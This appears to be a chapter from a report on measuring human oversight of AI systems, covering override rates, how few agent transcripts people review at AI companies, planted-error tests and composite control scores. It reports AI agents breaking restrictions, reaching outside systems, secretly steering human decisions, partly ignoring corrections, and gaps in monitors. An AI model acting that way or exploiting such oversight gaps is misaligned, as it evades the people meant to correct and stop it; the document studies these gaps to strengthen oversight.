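Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a security newsletter, reports that users approve 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests. Like any compliance rate, this is hard to judge without knowing how many of the requests were bad. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, D the detection rate and F the false override rate, then

Override rate = e × D + (1 − e) × F

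An activity log records how often reviewers approved requests, but not what share of the requests were bad, or how often reviewers approved the good ones and the bad ones. If reviewers approved 93 per cent of requests and 1 per cent were bad, at least six of every seven refusals were unnecessary. If 30 per cent were bad, the same approval rate means that reviewers approved at least 23 bad requests for every 100 they received.

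Trends have the same problem. Suppose the officers at the benefits agency reject 5 per cent of flags before a software update and 3 per cent after it, and never reject a sound flag. The system may now make fewer errors, all of which the officers still catch, or it may make as many as before, and the officers now miss two in every five.

Success rates can help explain a drop in interventions. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that among Anthropic staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If the agent got better, we would hope to see fewer interventions. But the success rate is an imperfect substitute for the error rate, because an agent can finish its task and damage something else in the process.

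Anthropic argues from its study that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It prefers rules based on whether people are in a position to intervene when it matters. The company sells the agent and would benefit from fewer compulsory approvals, but its argument is plausible. However, if nothing went seriously wrong in an ordinary week, the log contains little evidence that people could have intervened.

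### How long people look, and at how much

Logs also record how long a reviewer took. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that banks publish a testable claim about each agent, including its level of autonomy. At one of these levels, a person approves every material action and sees exactly which resource it will affect. The claim that an agent operates at this level fails if the approval logs show "reflexive acceptance".

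To apply this, an auditor needs a rule for which approvals count as reflexive. Adults read about 240 words a minute, so a reviewer who approved a 600-word request after four seconds hadn't read it. The same reasoning applies to Cigna's doctors, who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. Timing can show that a reviewer didn't read a request, but not that she did, because a request can stay open for ten minutes while she does something else.

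Review time matters only when a person reviews the work, and people review very little of what AI agents do inside AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gathers the companies' own figures on how they supervise the agents that help to build new AI systems. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 such agents at work at any moment. AI monitors read the agents' transcripts and flag roughly 100,000 a week. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people read about 50.

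The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so there must be 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore read one in every one to two million. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. By a similar calculation, people reviewed between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 runs of OpenAI's internal coding agents.

AI agents can produce far more text than people can read. When OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, about 10,000 coordinated agents worked for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens, or word fragments. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to read them all. Software checked the proof, which established that the theorem is true without anyone having to read all the tokens, but that check does not cover what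 else the agents did.

People may review only a tiny share of AI agents' work and still provide enough oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. The share of transcripts that people read is evidence only of how much it gets. If most of the agents' work is trivial, reading 50 transcripts may be enough, provided they are the ones that most need review.

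They would not be the right ones if the company picked them at random. If 1,000 of 100 million transcripts recorded serious misbehaviour, a random 50 would have about one chance in 2,000 of including any of them. Human review therefore depends on every stage before it:

Share of bad runs that people catch = share monitored × share flagged × share passed on by the filter × share recognised by the reader

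Each share counts only the bad runs that reached that stage. If the monitors cover 95 per cent of the bad runs and flag 90 per cent of those, the filter passes on half of the flagged runs, and the readers recognise 80 per cent of those, people catch 34 per cent of all the bad runs. These rates are made up, because nobody has published the last two for an AI company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on tests of its automated monitoring, but Pistillo and colleagues quote the company's admission that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps".

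The first share is harder to establish than it looks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which the company believed its models could have reached the internet. The search found three cases of models getting into real outside systems. In August, while gathering material for an outside evaluator, Anthropic identified more transcripts that the search had missed, one of which contained a fourth case, from January. An auditor who checked only the 141,000 transcripts would have concluded that the search was complete, because the mistake was in choosing which transcripts to search.

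Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found the same four cases and no others of similar or worse severity. This is good evidence that it had not overlooked many more, though weaker than a human check of the same size would provide, because a monitor may share blind spots with the agents it watches, as Pistillo and colleagues warn. They also report that some agents at OpenAI have run without monitoring. An organisation that calculates its coverage from monitored runs will leave such cases out.

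### Eighteen minutes to a reader, hours to a stop

Control requires stopping a problem as well as finding it. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which an internal agent broke its restrictions. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended 2.5 hours after that.

OpenAI could truthfully report that a person was looking at the problem within 18 minutes, but the agent kept running for up to 2 hours and 48 minutes after the behaviour began. Almost nine-tenths of that time passed after the reviewer started, so a faster monitor would have made little difference. From OpenAI's documents on another incident, Pistillo and colleagues infer that reviewers should either dismiss a flag quickly or pause the agent within 30 minutes.

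They propose that companies report all three delays: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to an effective remedy. It would help to split the last delay at the moment someone orders the system to stop. Before giving the order, a reviewer may spend two hours working out what happened or waiting for a manager's permission, which are problems of staffing and authority. If she gives the order at once and then has to wait for the system to stop, the problem is command compliance. The log can separate this delay from the others only if it records when someone gave the order.

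Typical review delays are a poor guide to delays in an emergency. Anthropic reports that people almost always complete their reviews within a week of the transcript. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that needed human attention, reviewers who together read 50 a week would need almost two years to clear them. Pistillo and colleagues concede that a company could speed up its reviews in a crisis, but they doubt it could do so enough. They want governments to treat a lengthening delay as an alarm.

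An organisation can measure the last delay without waiting for an incident. The benefits officer who has never pressed the suspend button could press it on a quiet morning while a colleague notes when payments stop. This drill takes little effort and shows whether the button works, but it doesn't test the hardest part of a real case, which is deciding that the system needs stopping.

### Low risk, doubtful safeguards

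If agents are under so little human review and no catastrophe has followed, one may ask whether the review matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR in October 2026, bears directly on this question. It examines Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended.

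Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models with their developers' intentions. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

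Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report and describe the exercise as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and the conclusions did not change during its own review.

In its report, Anthropic also argues these questions separately. It concludes that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage. For the worst case, in which a model is pervasively misaligned and nobody knows it, Anthropic claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

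So an outcome measure and a safeguard measure give different verdicts on the same system, and both can be correct. A formula from Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, shows how:

Expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average severity of the harm

The rate of harm depends on how often a system fails and how often those failures get past its safeguards, and a safeguard mainly affects the second. If a system fails once in 1,000 runs and its safeguards stop nine failures in ten, harm occurs once in 10,000 runs. If a new version fails once in 10,000 runs but its safeguards stop only half of the failures, harm occurs once in 20,000 runs. The rate of harm has halved, although each failure is five times as likely to get past the safeguards.

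Limited capability keeps the product low for Anthropic's agents, and each new generation of models weakens that protection. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks after the first review and with much more access, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had presented a pilot assessment of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues quote its judgement that such agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small deployments outside their company's control.

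### How a planted-error test works

To measure a safeguard before a serious failure occurs, an organisation needs test failures that do no harm. At the benefits agency, a tester outside the review team could copy 100 closed claims that the agency knows to be honest, change the identifying details, attach a fraud flag to each, and add them to the officers' queues over several weeks. The officers know that the agency runs tests but not which claims are tests. The tester makes sure that no decision on a copy affects a real payment, and counts how many of the false flags the officers reject. If she also plants flagged claims that the agency knows to be fraudulent, she can count how many correct flags they reject.

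The test result can be combined with the ordinary override log to estimate how many real errors the officers missed. Suppose the officers catch 80 per cent of the planted errors, and last month they also rejected 40 real flags that a second check confirmed as wrong. If they catch real errors as often as planted ones, there were about 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 wrong flags, and ten families lost their payments without anyone noticing. If they catch only half of the real errors, there were 80 wrong flags and 40 such families. The estimate therefore depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. Software engineers call this method error seeding and have long used it to estimate how many bugs remain in a program.

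Other industries already run planted-error tests. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto the live X-ray feeds of airport screeners to measure how often they spot them. American clinical laboratories must process samples whose true results are known to the testers but not to the laboratory, alongside samples from real patients, and they face sanctions if they do badly. The airport test measures a person's attention during a normal shift, while the laboratory test covers a whole process, including the equipment. A benefits agency would have reason to use both kinds of test.

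Apollo Research used planted errors to test the automated reviewers in Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products. It inserted failures of varying severity into records of real agent activity to see how many the reviewers would miss. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers who come after such automated reviewers, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

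### How many errors to plant

A test with only a few planted errors gives little evidence of the true detection rate. In each row of this table, the officers catch 80 per cent of the planted errors, and the last column gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | Plausible true detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 56% to 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 66% to 90% |
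| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

With 20 planted errors, the agency can't distinguish an excellent team from one that misses two errors in five. Halving the uncertainty range takes about four times as many planted errors.

If the agency has to show that its officers catch more than 80 per cent of errors, they must score above 80 per cent in the test. A team that really catches 90 per cent needs about 85 planted errors to have a four-in-five chance of showing that it catches more than 80 per cent. Even with no misses, a test needs 59 planted errors to show that officers miss fewer than 5 per cent, and 299 to show that they miss fewer than 1 per cent.

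These calculations assume that each error is an independent trial, which isn't true if some officers read more carefully than others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of errors each officer sees and ρ measures how similar one officer's results are to each other. Suppose ten officers see ten errors each and ρ is 0.2. The 100 errors then carry about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the agency would learn more by giving five errors to each of 20 officers.

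Time also limits how many planted errors a test can include. An officer who handles 100 flags a day, two of them planted errors, will need 50 working days to see 100 planted errors. Planting ten a day would cut this to ten working days, but errors would then be much more common than usual, which would change the job the test is meant to measure.

Testing the human reviewers at an AI company is even harder. Pistillo and colleagues propose an end-to-end miss rate, the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the people. But at Anthropic, people read only about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. If planted flaws passed the filter at the same rate, the company would have to plant thousands for a few to reach a reader. Testing the stages separately makes more sense. Some flaws can be planted in the agents' activity to test the monitors and the filter, and others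 placed directly among the 50 transcripts that people read each week. Placing 100 flaws among those transcripts at five a week would take 20 weeks, and the company would probably have changed its agents and monitors by then.

### Giving credit only for tested oversight

Several proposals from 2026 would change what an organisation must do before counting human review as a safeguard. Srivastava would credit a safeguard only when someone has shown that it works under realistic failure. *R-BED* grades controls on a four-step scale by how well the evidence shows that they work, and separately grades how independent that evidence is. It also requires human reviewers to be competent and independent, in addition to having the information, time and authority that an accountability chain already requires.

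Srivastava illustrates the method with an invented agent that handles customer refunds. The agent completes its tasks well enough to look ready for use, but one of its controls has a serious weakness. His procedure records the lack of proof that the control works as missing evidence and never treats an unresolved question as a pass. He says nobody has yet tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

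Hsu and colleagues would let a bank start with its own assertion about an agent, labeled as an assertion. The claim moves up a level when the bank tests the agent in its own environment, and again when a qualified outsider runs the same tests. A reader would then know whether a bank's claim that "a person approves every payment" rests on a policy document or an independent test.

In both schemes, a new model, an extra tool or wider permissions can void earlier evidence in whole or in part. This matters for human review because a test measures how people perform with a particular system. If an update makes the system's errors rarer or better written, the old detection rate no longer shows how well officers catch them.

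Pistillo and colleagues would extend planted tests from routine review to the largest decisions, such as whether to release a model. A company would list the decisions that it reserves for people, and testers would slip flawed proposals among those that AI agents submit for approval. The score is the share of flawed proposals that people reject. They support the idea with a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. Some would have picked that option anyway, so the figure should be compared with what people choose when the agent favours nothing. The table's figure of 85 planted errors is also too high for a test of release decisions, because a company that makes a dozen such decisions a year can't hide that many flawed proposals among them. It could use simulated decisions or accept a rough result.

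Apollo Research runs planted-error tests on AI companies' monitors, so it would benefit if these tests became standard. But the case for them doesn't depend on trusting Apollo, because without them undiscovered errors go uncounted.

The main alternative to planting errors is to look later for real ones that got past review. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies do this through retrospectives on AI-generated work. Retrospectives miss any defects that never come to light, and Chan and colleagues rate them as needing the most effort of the measures of oversight they recommend to companies.

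### Objections and replies

People behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues expect planted tests to overstate how well reviewers do in real work. Testers can reduce this effect by planting few errors, at irregular intervals, and making the planted cases indistinguishable from real ones. Even if some of the effect remains, the result can still serve as an upper limit on real performance. If officers catch only 40 per cent of wrong flags when they suspect a test, they are unlikely to do better when they don't.

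Suspicion can even be useful, since an officer who thinks any flag might be a test has a reason to read them all. But if the testing causes this vigilance, the score holds only while officers believe that tests continue, so the agency can't run one campaign, publish the score and stop.

A more serious problem is that planted errors are artificial. Testers can invent only the mistakes they can imagine, and crude errors make reviewers look better than they are. The best remedy is to plant errors the system really made, taken from successful appeals and corrected files, and to vary how hard they are to spot. Even then, the sample leans towards errors that somebody noticed. The agency can check for this later. If officers missed the errors that surface on appeal far more often than the planted ones, the planted ones were too easy. A high score also doesn't show that reviewers would catch a kind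 of failure nobody has seen.

Staff may also change how they work to improve their scores. If the agency publishes detection rates and punishes low ones, an officer can protect herself by rejecting any flag that seems doubtful. Planting correct flags as well as wrong ones will reveal this, provided that the agency reports how often officers reject each kind. An agency could also use a poor score to blame an officer for a workload that nobody could manage. Comparing results across workloads is a fairer use of the data. If detection falls from 80 to 50 per cent when the daily quota doubles, the person who set the quota should explain the drop.

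Finally, human review is already expensive, and planted-error tests add to the cost. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. Planting two cases in every 100 adds about 2 per cent to the reviewers' workload, plus the cost of preparing the cases. That is a small addition to the cost of oversight, and it helps show whether the other 98 per cent of the reviewers' effort achieves anything.

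A human checkpoint may achieve little. The executive argues that it may still be necessary for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene, as long as the bank can explain what risk it controls. A benefits agency might likewise keep an officer whose review catches few errors so that someone answers for each decision, but it should then tell families plainly what her role is.

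## Combining several measures into one score

An agency that traces its decisions, plants errors among its claims and tests its suspend button gets several results, which may disagree. A single score could make it easier to decide whether to keep using the fraud system, but the score depends on how far the agency lets strength in one part of control make up for weakness in another.

### Four rules for combining measures

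The two fraud systems compared earlier score differently under different rules for combining the measures. In this table, every measure runs from 0 to 1. The trust ratings of 6.1 and 4.2, which were on a scale from 1 to 7, become 0.85 and 0.53 after subtracting 1 and dividing by 6.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability-chain integrity | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Trust | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Operator compliance | 0.97 | 0.93 |
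| Detection rate | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| **Average, equal weights** | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| **Product** | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| **Weakest link** | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| **Separate minimum of 0.75 for each** | Fails on detection | Fails on trust |

A *weighted average* multiplies each measure by a weight and adds up the results, so a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another at a fixed rate. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) points out that the weights set this rate, although people usually read them as statements of importance. With equal weights, System B is just ahead. If detection counts for a fifth of the total instead of a quarter, and the other three measures share the rest equally, System A wins by 0.79 to 0.78, although its reviewers miss four errors in five.

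A *product* multiplies the measures together. A strong measure can partly compensate for a weak one, since doubling one offsets halving another, but a measure at zero brings the whole score to zero. The product also shrinks as measures are added. Six measures at 0.9 give 0.53, so a threshold that suits three measures is too strict for six. Taking the sixth root of a six-measure product, which gives the *geometric mean*, removes this effect.

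A *weakest-link score* equals the lowest measure, so improving any other measure leaves it unchanged. With *separate minimum levels*, there is no combined score. The system passes only if each measure reaches its own minimum, and the result is a list of the measures that fell short.

Trust is System B's weakest measure, but a low trust score isn't always a fault. Every combining rule assumes that more of each measure is better, so changing the rule can't fix a measure for which that is false. Reviewers who trust a system less may be judging it correctly, and a reviewer with 100 per cent compliance never corrects anything. If the agency keeps only the chain and the detection rate, System B wins under every rule in the table.

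People can disagree about whether human involvement should raise or lower a score. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) proposes an "Agentic Oversight Index" for personal AI agents that starts from the value an agent delivers and subtracts a penalty for the supervision it needs. That makes sense for a customer who wants to save time. But a regulator who used the index to measure control would give the highest scores to the agents that people supervise least.

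### The Control Quality Score

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a weakest-link score for human control of military AI agents, which can interpret orders, make plans and use tools over long missions. Sahoo wants to measure control continuously, rather than treat it as something a commander either has or lacks, so that an agent loses freedom to act as control weakens. The Control Quality Score has six parts, each scaled from 0 to 1. The paper illustrates the score with an invented mission involving eight surveillance drones at a river crossing, and the table gives the readings 28 minutes in.

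| Part | What it measures | Minute 28 | Alert if below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | How closely the agent's reading of instructions matches what operators meant | 0.91 | 0.7 |
| Correction | How much the agent changes its behaviour after a correction, against the change ordered | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Beliefs | How close the agent's confidence in key assessments is to the operator's, judged by the widest gap | 0.58 | 0.6 |
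| Allowance | How much of the agent's budget for irreversible actions is left | 0.71 | 0.3 |
| Synchronisation | How recently the operator confirmed the agent's state | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Swarm | The share of agents that answer test orders properly and act on their last orders | 1.00 | 0.7 |

The lowest reading decides how much the agents may do:

| Score | Level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | The mission continues with routine monitoring |
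| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated monitoring | More status checks and more test orders |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted autonomy | Reversible actions only, and a frozen allowance |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal autonomy | Holding position, with explicit permission for each action |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | A preset response such as returning to base |

Software outside the agents enforces these limits, so an agent can't reason its way around them. Any score below 0.6 also triggers a review after the mission.

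In the scenario, an enemy feeds the drones false sensor data at minute 23, and three of them register an important target near the crossing. The commander tells all eight to disregard it. One of the three acknowledges the order but makes only 40 per cent of the required change.

The response depends on the combining rule. The minimum is 0.58, which restricts the drones to reversible actions. The average is 0.78, which would only increase monitoring. The product is 0.20, which would confine them to holding position. That is only just above the limit for the safe state, so a synchronisation reading of 0.79 instead of 0.80 would have sent the drones home.

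The comparison is a little unfair to the product, because Sahoo set the five levels with the minimum in mind. At the start of the mission, when nothing was wrong, the product was already down to 0.81. But the comparison shows that a threshold is meaningless unless the combining rule is specified. If a treaty required "a control score of at least 0.6" without naming the rule, this mission would pass or fail depending on which rule was used.

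### Testing the score

None of the six parts measures the accountability chain or the commander's trust in the drones. Sahoo assigns duties to developers, buyers, commanders and regulators, but those assignments could be missing or false while the score stayed at 0.92. The part for beliefs rewards agreement, even when the shared belief is false. If the commander had also believed the false sensor data, the gap between her confidence and the drones' would have stayed small, and the reading would have stayed high. An operator with strong automation bias would therefore score very well on this part.

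The allowance can restrict the system even when control is intact. It measures how much of the agents' budget for irreversible actions is left, so it falls during any mission that involves such actions, however obedient the agents are. Once they have used more than 40 per cent, the reading drops below 0.6, and the whole system goes to restricted autonomy with its allowance frozen. The commander then has to step in before the agents can use the rest, although the allowance's own alert comes only when 30 per cent is left.

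The scenario has this problem. At minute 33 the allowance reading is 0.71, and at minute 45 the overall score is 0.86, which is impossible under the minimum rule unless the allowance went up. Commanders may authorise a refill, but the scenario describes none. Without one, the drones would have stayed under elevated monitoring at best.

The treatment of the disobeyed order is more worrying. An agent that carries out 40 per cent of a correction gets 0.67 on that part, because Sahoo divides by a target of 0.6. If every other reading had been perfect, the only result would have been closer monitoring. But at minutes 0 and 33 the scenario uses the raw figures of 0.92 and 0.88, which implies a target of 1. With a target of 1 throughout, the reading at minute 28 would have been 0.40, on the edge of minimal autonomy.

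Sahoo did not derive the thresholds from data and lists calibration as a limitation. Measurement error would also tend to lower the score, because the score is the lowest of six noisy readings. If all six parts were really at 0.85 and each reading had a typical error of 0.05, the score would average about 0.79, and a well-controlled mission would spend much of its time under elevated monitoring.

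An enemy can also exploit a minimum rule, since corrupting one reading is enough to make a whole formation stand down. Sahoo calls this attack "denial-of-governance". The proposed defences are to keep the thresholds secret and vary them at random within approved limits. Secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check the score, though Sahoo hopes that states will use it to verify treaties.

The compliance probes would be worth keeping even if the score were not. The commander regularly sends small, harmless orders that the agents can't distinguish from real ones, and records whether they obey. This tests command compliance during a mission, much as planted-error tests measure human reviewers.

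### An index for autonomous cyber weapons

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted average to score meaningful human control over cyber weapons that choose their own targets and actions without a person approving each one. The index has five parts: how well the state that deploys the weapon understands it, how well the state can predict it, how well the state can override it, how much time the state has to step in, and how well the state can audit the weapon's actions afterwards.

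They set the threshold by imagining a system that only just satisfies two rules of the law of war. Proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, fixes the required override score at 1 − 1/R, where R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. They choose R = 15, which gives 0.93. Distinction, the duty to tell civilian targets from military ones, fixes the other four scores at π, the probability that the most civilian-looking target is in fact civilian. The threshold is the weighted average of these required scores:

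Threshold = 0.7 × π + 0.3 × (1 − 1/R)

The required score is 0.875 if π is 0.85, and 0.98 if the targets are certainly civilian. The next table compares these required scores with the scores of two of the paper's cases. One is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that kept access to critical infrastructure in the United States for at least five years. The other is a hypothetical system for defending networks, with a public legal review, logged actions and a working kill switch.

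| Part | Weight | Required at π = 0.85 | Volt Typhoon | Invented defensive system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Predict | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Override | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Time | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Audit | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | 0.875 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Volt Typhoon scored highest of the eleven real operations rated, and the other ten scored from 0.19 to 0.44. All eleven failed. The invented system passes only if π is 0.90 or lower, so it would also fail if its targets were certainly civilian, such as hospitals.

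Nayak and colleagues present the weights and scores as illustrations, and they tested how much the results depended on them. When they varied the weight on override from 0.15 to 0.45, the threshold for π = 0.85 stayed between 0.86 and 0.89. Dropping any one part changed no verdict. Volt Typhoon, the real operation closest to passing, would pass only if all its scores rose by 0.21. The invented system would fail if all its scores fell by 0.04.

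Nayak and colleagues also had three separate copies of a language model rate the twelve cases from the scoring guide. The copies agreed closely with one another but gave the real operations lower scores than the researchers had. They scored the invented system at 0.80 to 0.82, below the threshold. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves open whether any usable system could pass.

When public reports did not cover an aspect of an operation, Nayak and colleagues gave the lower score. This favours their finding, because low scores make it easier to conclude that an operation failed. They describe it as a bias against the finding. The wide margin limits the effect of this bias.

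The averaging is a bigger weakness. In a footnote, Nayak and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 1.0 on four parts and 0.60 on override. Its total is 0.88, so it passes, although its override score is far below the required 0.93. By the same arithmetic, a system that keeps no logs but is otherwise perfect would score 0.90 and pass, even though nobody could reconstruct what it had done. They therefore require a check of each part as well as the total. With that check in place, the total doesn't affect the verdict, because any system that reaches the required score on every part also reaches the threshold for the total.

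The separate check also shows how close the invented system is to failing. Its prediction score is exactly the required 0.85, so even the smallest drop would make it fail, while its total would still look comfortable.

### Links that cannot compensate

Averages suit some subjects because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A country with weak exports and strong domestic demand, for example, may do as well as one with the reverse. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) argues that a route to an accountable decision doesn't work this way. Clear principles don't help if nobody has the authority to decide a case, and a clear rule may still fail the person it affects if there is no way to appeal.

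Poudyal collected 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia and checked whether they could settle 15 scenarios, such as an AI agent representing a student in an appeal. Each of the 75 pairs of university and scenario received scores from 0 to 3 on six links: whether the documents recognise the situation, give someone authority, agree with one another, describe a procedure, protect the people affected, and provide for revision. Instead of adding up the scores, Poudyal treated a case as unresolved if even one link was broken, for example because a procedure was missing or an office was named with no criteria for deciding.

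By this standard, 55 of the 75 cases had no complete route to a decision. Universities could handle 16 of the 25 cases in which AI only assisted a person, four of the 25 in which a person delegated a task to it, and none of the 25 in which it acted on its own authority. The most common fault, in 50 cases, was that the documents named someone responsible in general terms but gave no adequate criteria or process for the decision.

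Poudyal's published averages show what a single score would have hidden. In the cases where AI only assisted, the mean over the six links was 2.35 out of 3, or 78 per cent. A university official would probably be pleased with that figure, yet more than a third of those cases were unresolved.

Poudyal scored every case alone, considered only public documents, and has not validated the thresholds against what universities do when such cases arise. Staff may find a sensible solution where the documents have none. The number of failures also depends on how strict the cut-off is, so the figure of 55 is less informative than the pattern of broken links.

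Srivastava also rejects combined scores. His *R-BED* sorts evidence about an AI system under thirteen headings, covering technical failures, controls and consequences. It doesn't score, weight or multiply the headings, so that good evidence about accuracy can't make up for missing evidence about a safeguard. He does multiply in his formula for expected loss, because it follows a sequence of events with measurable probabilities and amounts of harm. Ratings such as "0.7 for understanding" are neither probabilities nor amounts of harm, so multiplying them gives a number with no clear meaning.

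Even when it makes sense to multiply scores, it is easy to understate the uncertainty of the product. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) illustrates this with a chain of two agents whose overall score is the product of their separate scores. Both scores came from the same 300 test cases and had a correlation of 0.71. Treating them as independent led to a firm conclusion, which no longer held once the correlation was included. If two scores with that correlation are equally uncertain, the correct interval for their product is about 30 per cent wider than the one that assumes independence.

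### One number or several

A single number is most useful when someone has to act quickly. A commander watching eight drones has no time to weigh six trends against one another, and software can restrict the drones when the score falls below a fixed level, before she has worked out what is wrong. A score also makes it easy to see whether control is getting better or worse. The OECD handbook on indexes that compare countries adds that a headline figure attracts public attention and can promote accountability. Journalists are more likely to report that a benefits agency's oversight score has halved than to report on six separate indicators.

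Critics of such indexes mainly object that the weights are arbitrary. The agency that gives detection a fifth of the total has made a judgment about families who lose their payments, and people who see only the combined score can't object to that judgment. According to a more recent OECD publication, users often misinterpret composite indexes because it is hard to see how they are made.

A total also doesn't show what is wrong. A Control Quality Score of 0.58 can mean that the drones believe false information, that they ignore orders or that they have used 42 per cent of their allowance. The commander would have to reset the drones' beliefs in the first case, take the disobedient drone out of service in the second, and perhaps only approve a refill in the third. For this reason, Sahoo's dashboard shows the six readings beside the total.

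The OECD handbook recommends repeating the calculation with other weights, other combining rules and some indicators left out, and publishing the range of results. The rating of the drones at minute 28 would vary widely, because changing the combining rule alone moves it across three levels. The ratings of the eleven cyber operations would change little, because each operation falls short on every part.

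The right rule depends on the decision. For an alarm during a mission, a weakest-link score is reasonable if an unnecessary pause does much less harm than a loss of control. An agency deciding whether to approve a fraud system has time to look at each measure, so separate minimum levels suit it better. Nuclear and car-safety regulators also use rules based on several measures. An average can show a trend in measures that can make up for one another, but it is a poor basis for approving anything whose safety depends on every part.

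### When a measure becomes a target

All of these rules assume that the measures stay as informative as they were when the agency chose them. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that they often don't. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once people used them for control, and Strathern later extended the point to measures in general, which tend to lose their value once people treat them as targets. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) lists several ways this happens, including selecting on the measure, intervening to change it, and deliberately gaming it. It also cites work arguing that institutions keep relying on formal indicators because they are easy to read and to defend when someone demands an explanation.

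NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how many days of nursing-home rehabilitation a patient would need. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents that set a target for NaviHealth's case managers. The total stay of a manager's patients had to be within 3 per cent of the algorithm's prediction in 2022, and within 1 per cent in 2023. Under the 2023 target, if the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay no more than 101 days between them.

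Former case managers said they risked discipline if they missed the target, whether or not the extra days were justified. One, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her partly for missing it. UnitedHealth said it did not give staff incentives to use the tool to deny care. It said medical directors use Medicare's criteria to decide coverage, and that the target was one of several measures of performance. The Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI* credits the STAT series with prompting new federal rules.

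If staff have no target to meet, the gap between predicted and actual stays is evidence of how good the algorithm is. If they have to close the gap, a small gap may only show that they cut off payment on the predicted day. The managers would then have lost their best way to find out whether the algorithm was wrong, and the algorithm would have looked better the more closely staff met the target.

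An agency that wants its reviewers to be more independent could make the opposite mistake and set a quota for overrides. System A's reviewers override 3 per cent of outputs and System B's override 7 per cent. Suppose a manager orders System A's reviewers to match System B's rate, and they pick the extra 400 overrides at random from the outputs they used to let stand. About 16 of these would correct an error and 384 would create one. System A's office would then make about 970 final errors, up from 600, while System B's office makes 400 with the same override rate.

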